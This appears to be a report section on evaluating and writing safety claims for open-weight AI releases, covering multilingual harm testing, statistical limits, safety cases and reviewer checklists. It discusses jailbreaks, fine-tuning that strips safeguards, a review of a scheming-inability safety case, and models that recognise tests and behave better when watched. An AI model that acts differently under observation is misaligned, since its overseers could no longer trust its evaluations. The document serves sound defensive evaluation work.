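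One remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest release. If the baseline were the strongest open model of January 2026 and the limit were a 20% increase, three successive rises of 5% would pass, since they total 16%. A fourth would bring the total to 22% and fail. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" route partly does this by restricting which models can serve as references. DeepSeek's requirement to record a model's cumulative contribution could serve the same purpose if the company names a starting date and sets a limit.

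A fixed baseline needs occasional revision because defences improve. Once software companies have repaired the vulnerabilities that a 2026 model could exploit, the ability to exploit them is less dangerous. The provider should explain any revision publicly and base it on evidence about defences. Competitors' release of stronger models is not a good enough reason to revise the baseline.

### A model that is weak in three areas and leads in one

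This example uses a hypothetical model that is very good at hacking and unremarkable at everything else. The scores are invented, and higher scores mean more dangerous capability.

| Area | New model | Strongest open-weight reference | Frontier reference | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 78 | 60 | 75 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 55 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 35 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
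| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 65 | L1 |
| Average | 46 | 53 | 73 | |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area instead of averaging across them. On average, the model looks less dangerous than what people can already download, but it is at L3 for cyberattacks, and its low scores elsewhere can't make up for that.

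DeepSeek could still approve the model for its own website, where it can use guardrails and ban accounts. To assess the weights for release, its testers would need to turn off the guardrails and measure how close the model comes to a red line. Suppose the red line is completing an attack on a defended corporate network without human help, and the model usually gets about halfway. The committee would have to decide whether that leaves enough margin. It should consider how much further the model might get with better tools or more training, because users will try both after release. The margin is small if a week of extra training would enable the model to complete the attack.

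DeepSeek could also remove some of the cyber capability, as Moonshot did by filtering security data out of K3.1 Pro's training. If this lowered the cyber score from 78 to 65, the model would drop to L2 but would still be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The score would have to fall below 60 for the model to reach L1.

The choice of test can change the level as well. Amazon (2026) compared its Ergo model with other open-weight models on several coding benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on DeepSWE, with 77.9 to Ergo's 74.2, but Ergo came first on FrontierSWE v2, with 31.5 to Kimi's 29.3. These benchmarks don't measure dangerous capabilities, but rankings can also change between tests that do. A provider should choose its tests and reference models before it sees the new model's scores, or it could pick the combination that gives the lowest level.

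### If the reference scores are only in English or Chinese

So far, the example has assumed that one score describes a model in every language. Suppose instead that all the manipulation scores in the table came from English tests, and that someone then repeats those tests in Vietnamese:

| Manipulation test | New model | Strongest open-weight reference | Frontier reference | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
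| English | 35 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Vietnamese | 40 | 25 | 60 | L2 |

In English, the new model is no more persuasive than the best model people can already download, but in Vietnamese it would be the most persuasive open-weight model by a wide margin. Someone running a propaganda campaign in Vietnam would have good reason to switch to it. If the provider considered only the English results, it could skip the red-line analysis and committee approval that the Vietnamese results require. For manipulation, the provider should therefore compare models within each language and apply the highest level it finds in any language.

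For cyberattacks, the comparison should instead use each model's best score in any language, since attackers can choose the model's strongest language. Suppose the new model scores 78 in English and 70 in Chinese, while the frontier reference scores 75 in English and 72 in Chinese. Testing only in Chinese would put the new model at L2, but comparing best scores would put it at L3, the right level for an attacker who can use English. The same applies to most chemical and biological tests.

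A provider needs to give its own model and its competitor's the same tasks in the same languages under the same conditions. Comparing its own model's Chinese score with the competitor's published English score would be worse than testing both models in either language, because part of the difference could come from the language or the translation of the test.

This would add considerably to the work, since the provider has to test the reference models as well as its own. It can download the open-weight ones, but it normally can't turn off a closed competitor's guardrails, and blocked answers would make that model look less capable than it is. This would lower the frontier score and put more new models at L3, which is at least an error on the cautious side. Missing open-weight scores are more worrying, because without them the provider can't know whether its model is the first to be really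 good at manipulation in a particular language. If it can test only a few languages besides English and Chinese, it should start with those in which its new model has improved most over earlier open models.

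## Writing a safety claim, and checking someone else's

A provider that publishes its weights also has to tell people what its tests found. Nobody could check a launch announcement that called a model "safe in over 100 languages and compliant with the AI Act", because readers wouldn't know which version the provider tested, in which languages, or what it counted as safe.

Few open releases come with enough testing to support a better claim. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

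### What a usable claim must name

| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Version 1.0, with the file's checksum | People apply the result to a later version or a compressed copy |
| Test object | Bare weights, no system prompt | Readers expect the download to have protection that came from the host's guardrails |
| Languages | Twenty named languages, with a result for each | Readers assume an English result covers Hausa |
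| Harms | Fraud, hate, violent crime, self-harm, health advice | Readers take a low rate for hate speech as evidence about weapons |
| Assumed effort of a misuser | Direct requests, without jailbreaks or retraining | Readers apply a result about casual users to determined attackers |
| Grading method | Automated judge; native speakers checked a sample | Harmful answers that the judge missed look like safety |
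| Date | Tests ended on 30 October 2026 | Nobody can tell which attacks and rival models the testers knew about |
| Evaluator | The provider's staff, or a named outside group and who paid it | Readers can't tell who had an interest in the result |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the code, so anyone can confirm that they have the file the evaluators tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends testing fixed versions of open-weight models with attack procedures that others can repeat.

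The harmful-output rate measured for Apertus 1.5 depends heavily on the test. Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 1.3% of direct requests and 31.5% of requests that used human-written jailbreaks, or 26.5% overall. In Neuwinger and colleagues' 60-language test, the same model's rate was 0.3% in English and 15.5% in Yoruba. A provider could truthfully publish any of these five figures as the model's harmful-output rate. More providers should be as frank as Xu and colleagues, who also say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its safety training.

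The assumed effort of a misuser is probably the hardest part to specify. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, with expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's

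A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, so a provider can't assume that unskilled people will have only the original. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A provider can therefore claim that removing them takes a certain amount of work, but not that it is impossible.

### How many clean prompts a claim needs

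Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to n test prompts. Its true harmful-output rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Clean prompts per language | 95% upper limit | Prompts for 20 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 8,000 |
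| 1,000 | 0.3% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60,000 |

The 20,000-answer plan described earlier had 400 matched prompts per language, so it could support a claim of "below 0.75%" at best. A claim of "below 0.1%" in 20 languages would take 60,000 prompts, and every answer would have to be safe.

A single harmful answer among 3,000 raises the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers to about 0.16%. Even a model with a true rate of 0.01% has a one-in-four chance of giving at least one harmful answer in a test that long. A provider might be tempted to repeat the test until no harmful answers appear, so it should fix the number of prompts in advance and report every run.

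Listing only the languages with clean results is misleading too. If a provider tests 100 languages, each language whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of getting onto the list by luck. The provider should publish results for all 100.

These limits assume accurate grading. If a judge catches only half of the harmful answers, they double.

Even 60,000 test prompts with no harmful answers would support a claim only about requests like those tested. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent and drawn at random from the requests the claim covers. Three thousand prompts made by inserting drug names into 30 templates give much less information than 3,000 unrelated ones. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, and nobody limits how often they can try when they run the weights themselves. If each rewording had an independent 0.1% chance of working, a program that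 tried 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### Rewriting the weak claim

For an invented model, a provider could replace "safe in over 100 languages and compliant with the AI Act" with these statements:

1. The training data includes 104 languages. The provider tested the model's safety in 20 of them, listed with their results, and has not tested the other 84.
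2. In October 2026, the provider's staff sent the bare weights of version 1.0 400 direct harmful requests per language, covering fraud, hate, violent crime, self-harm and health advice. None of the French answers was harmful, so the rate for requests like these is probably below 0.75%. In Hausa, 44 answers were harmful, or 11% (95% interval: 8 to 14%).
3. An automated judge graded the answers. Native speakers checked a sample in eight languages, including French and Hausa, but nobody has checked the grades in the other 12.
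4. With published jailbreaks in English, 30% of answers were harmful. The provider has not tested jailbreaks in other languages.
5. Two specialists spent three weeks training copies to be as capable as possible in biology. The best copy scored lower than Model Y, which people could already download, on four tests in English and Chinese.
6. The provider estimates the model's training compute at 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. It relies on the open-source exemption and has published its copyright policy and training summary. The Act did not separately require a safety evaluation.

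This version is longer and less flattering, but a clinic in northern Nigeria could use it to decide against an unfiltered Hausa chatbot. The last statement also prevents readers from mistaking legal compliance for a safety result. If the announcement has room for only one sentence, the provider could write "We tested the model in 20 of 104 languages, and harmful answers were most common in Hausa (11%)" and link to the rest.

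### What four kinds of evidence can show

| Evidence | What a good result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | The tested version seldom answers harmful requests like those in the set, in the languages tested | Whether it resists new wordings or retraining, or lacks the dangerous knowledge |
| Red-teaming | Testers with a stated amount of skill and time failed to get harmful help | That no successful attack exists, or how often ordinary users will get harmful answers |
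| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The model fails the hazardous tasks even after testers bypass its refusals | Whether it is safe from everyday harms, or what more training and better tools would add |
| Worst-case fine-tuning test | Copies made with a stated amount of data, money and time stayed below a stated level | What a better-funded attacker or a later method could achieve, or whether the original gives ordinary users safe answers |

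Fine-tuning tests are especially easy to do badly, because an attack with poorly chosen settings can make a weak safeguard look strong. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying many settings for each attack. It also notes that researchers' results are hard to compare because their data and settings differ so much. A provider should therefore report how many settings it tried and publish the results for the most harmful one. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that current defences "don't yet appear strong enough" to guarantee that a model stays safe after someone modifies it.

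### Safety cases when nobody can recall the model

A safety case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a safety claim in steps that a reviewer can challenge one by one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Providers of open weights usually don't know the application or the environment in which their model will be used.

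A safety claim can be absolute or marginal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an absolute claim, that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved businesses. Once people can download the model, the provider can't hold them to that use. A marginal claim, such as "at least as safe as the previous version" on certain tests, is easier to support, but it offers little reassurance if the previous version was unsafe.

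Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a detailed case for a hosted assistant. Their hypothetical model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the argument depends on its safeguards:

1. Specialists write harmful requests that represent a particular route to harm.
2. A red team tries to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how long each success takes.
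3. A mathematical model uses those times to estimate how much the assistant adds to the risk from novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
4. The estimate stays below a set threshold, even looking a month ahead.
5. If the risk rises towards the threshold, the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access within that month.
6. The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

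Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to hosted assistants. A provider of open weights can't carry out the last two steps, and it has to look much further ahead than a month, because people may still be using the model years later.

No complete public safety case for an open-weight release seems to exist. Putting together Tse and colleagues' framework, OpenAI's gpt-oss tests and the evidence on languages, such a case would have to argue that:

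1. The most dangerous copy that a well-resourced actor could plausibly make stays below a stated level of harm. The provider has to consider fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and merging with other models, as well as use with search tools.
2. The bare weights are safe enough for ordinary users in each named language, even if nobody adds a filter.
3. Typical harmless adaptations don't make the model much less safe.
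4. The safety margin is wide enough to allow for better attacks and tools in later years.

If the provider also argues that the release adds little risk, it has to name the models it used for comparison and the date.

The fourth step is the weakest, because nobody can test a model against a fine-tuning method that doesn't exist yet. O'Brien and colleagues cite researchers who have argued that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but they consider their own safeguards for open weights useful but not unbreakable.

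A small translation model may be so far below a dangerous level of capability that a one-page argument is enough to show it is safe. The provider of a model close to that level may be unable to honestly make that case. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, rules out publishing the weights of a model that could give non-experts expert-level guidance on chemical or biological weapons.

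### What an outside review found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an idea of how much work a proper review takes. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They praised the argument's clarity but found important gaps. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools and guardrails, or how long it was meant to stay valid.

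The reviewers also looked for ways the harm could happen without the abilities that Google DeepMind had tested. The argument assumed that an AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Similarly, if the provider of an open-weight model relies on the model's poor knowledge of pathogens, for example, a reviewer could ask what happens when a user gives it the relevant papers.

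The review was also limited, because the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and weren't sure whether the company had used the case to make any decision.

### A checklist for regulators and deployers

An organisation that deploys downloaded weights should write its own safety claim about its system. In a worked example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an imaginary company that vouches for its AI agent as configured, but not for the underlying model. The company should also state what its claim leaves out and how the system may change while the claim applies.

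| Subject | What to ask | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Who chose and paid the evaluator, and who could change the findings? | The provider could veto the report, or the fee depended on the result |
| Access | Did the evaluator have the weights and a version that doesn't refuse? | The provider makes claims about modified copies after tests through an API only |
| Contamination | Did the training data include the test prompts or close copies? | Results get much worse on reworded or newly written prompts |
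| Test recognition | Did anyone read the logs for signs that the model recognised the test? | The model often mentions being tested, and behaves better when it does |
| Refusals | How many capability tasks did the model refuse? | The evaluator counted refusals as inability |
| Changes | Does the checksum match, and what has changed since the test? | Someone has retrained or compressed the model, or given it new tools |

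An evaluator's independence doesn't make up for poor access to the model. Concordia AI worked for DeepSeek on good terms, but had access only through an API. The UK AI Security Institute favours audits with full access to open-weight models.

A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, by repeatedly adjusting the model and checking its score. Apertus's developers used three safety benchmarks this way while working on the model's alignment and held out the others, so the results on the held-out benchmarks are better evidence.

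Reviewers can check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, if it produces any, and by repeating some tasks with details that make them look like ordinary work. If the model behaves much worse in the realistic version, reviewers should give that version's result more weight.

Reviewers of open-weight models can download the same file and test it themselves, and even a small test can refute a claim. Suppose a provider reports a harmful-output rate of 1% in Swahili, and a reviewer finds five harmful answers to 100 similar prompts. If the true rate were 1%, five or more harmful answers would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The reviewer should have a Swahili speaker check the five answers and then ask the provider for an explanation.

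After changing a model, a deployer should repeat the tests that the change could affect, even if the law doesn't require it:

- After any fine-tuning, retest harmful output and refusals of harmless requests in the training language, in English and in a language the new data didn't include.
- If the new data covers a hazardous field such as biology or computer security, repeat the dangerous-capability evaluation as well.
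- If the model gets web search or other tools, repeat that evaluation with the tools switched on.
- After compressing the weights to fit smaller hardware, retest harmful output, especially in low-resource languages.
- After changing only the system prompt or a filter, retest the served model. The results for the bare weights still apply.

### What a provider can do after release

A provider can't recall downloaded copies, but it can publish a warning that names the affected versions and languages, release a corrected model, and ask hosts to replace the old one. It can also tell the people best placed to limit the damage. For example, if the model turns out to be good at exploiting certain software, that software's maintainers need to know before the public does.

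Detecting misuse is harder. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, checking modified copies on public sites, and sharing warnings with other developers. Providers can also add watermarks or fingerprints to help trace text or modified copies back to the original model, though a determined user can remove them. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

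### When a claim expires

A dated test result stays true. If version 1.0 gave no harmful answers to 400 French prompts in October 2026, that will still be a fact in 2030. But the conclusion that version 1.0 is safe for French speakers can become outdated even though the weights never change. A provider should review it when:

- someone publishes a jailbreak or fine-tuning method that works much better than those in the test
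- new tools let the model do things that it couldn't do during the test
- native speakers find that the judge missed many harmful answers
- people report real harm that the tests didn't anticipate
- the models used for a comparison are no longer a sensible baseline

The provider should also set a date for a routine review, because it will miss some of these changes. Six months seems reasonable for a capable model, while a small translation model could go longer. If the provider doesn't do the review, it should mark the claim as expired on the download page, where new users will see it.
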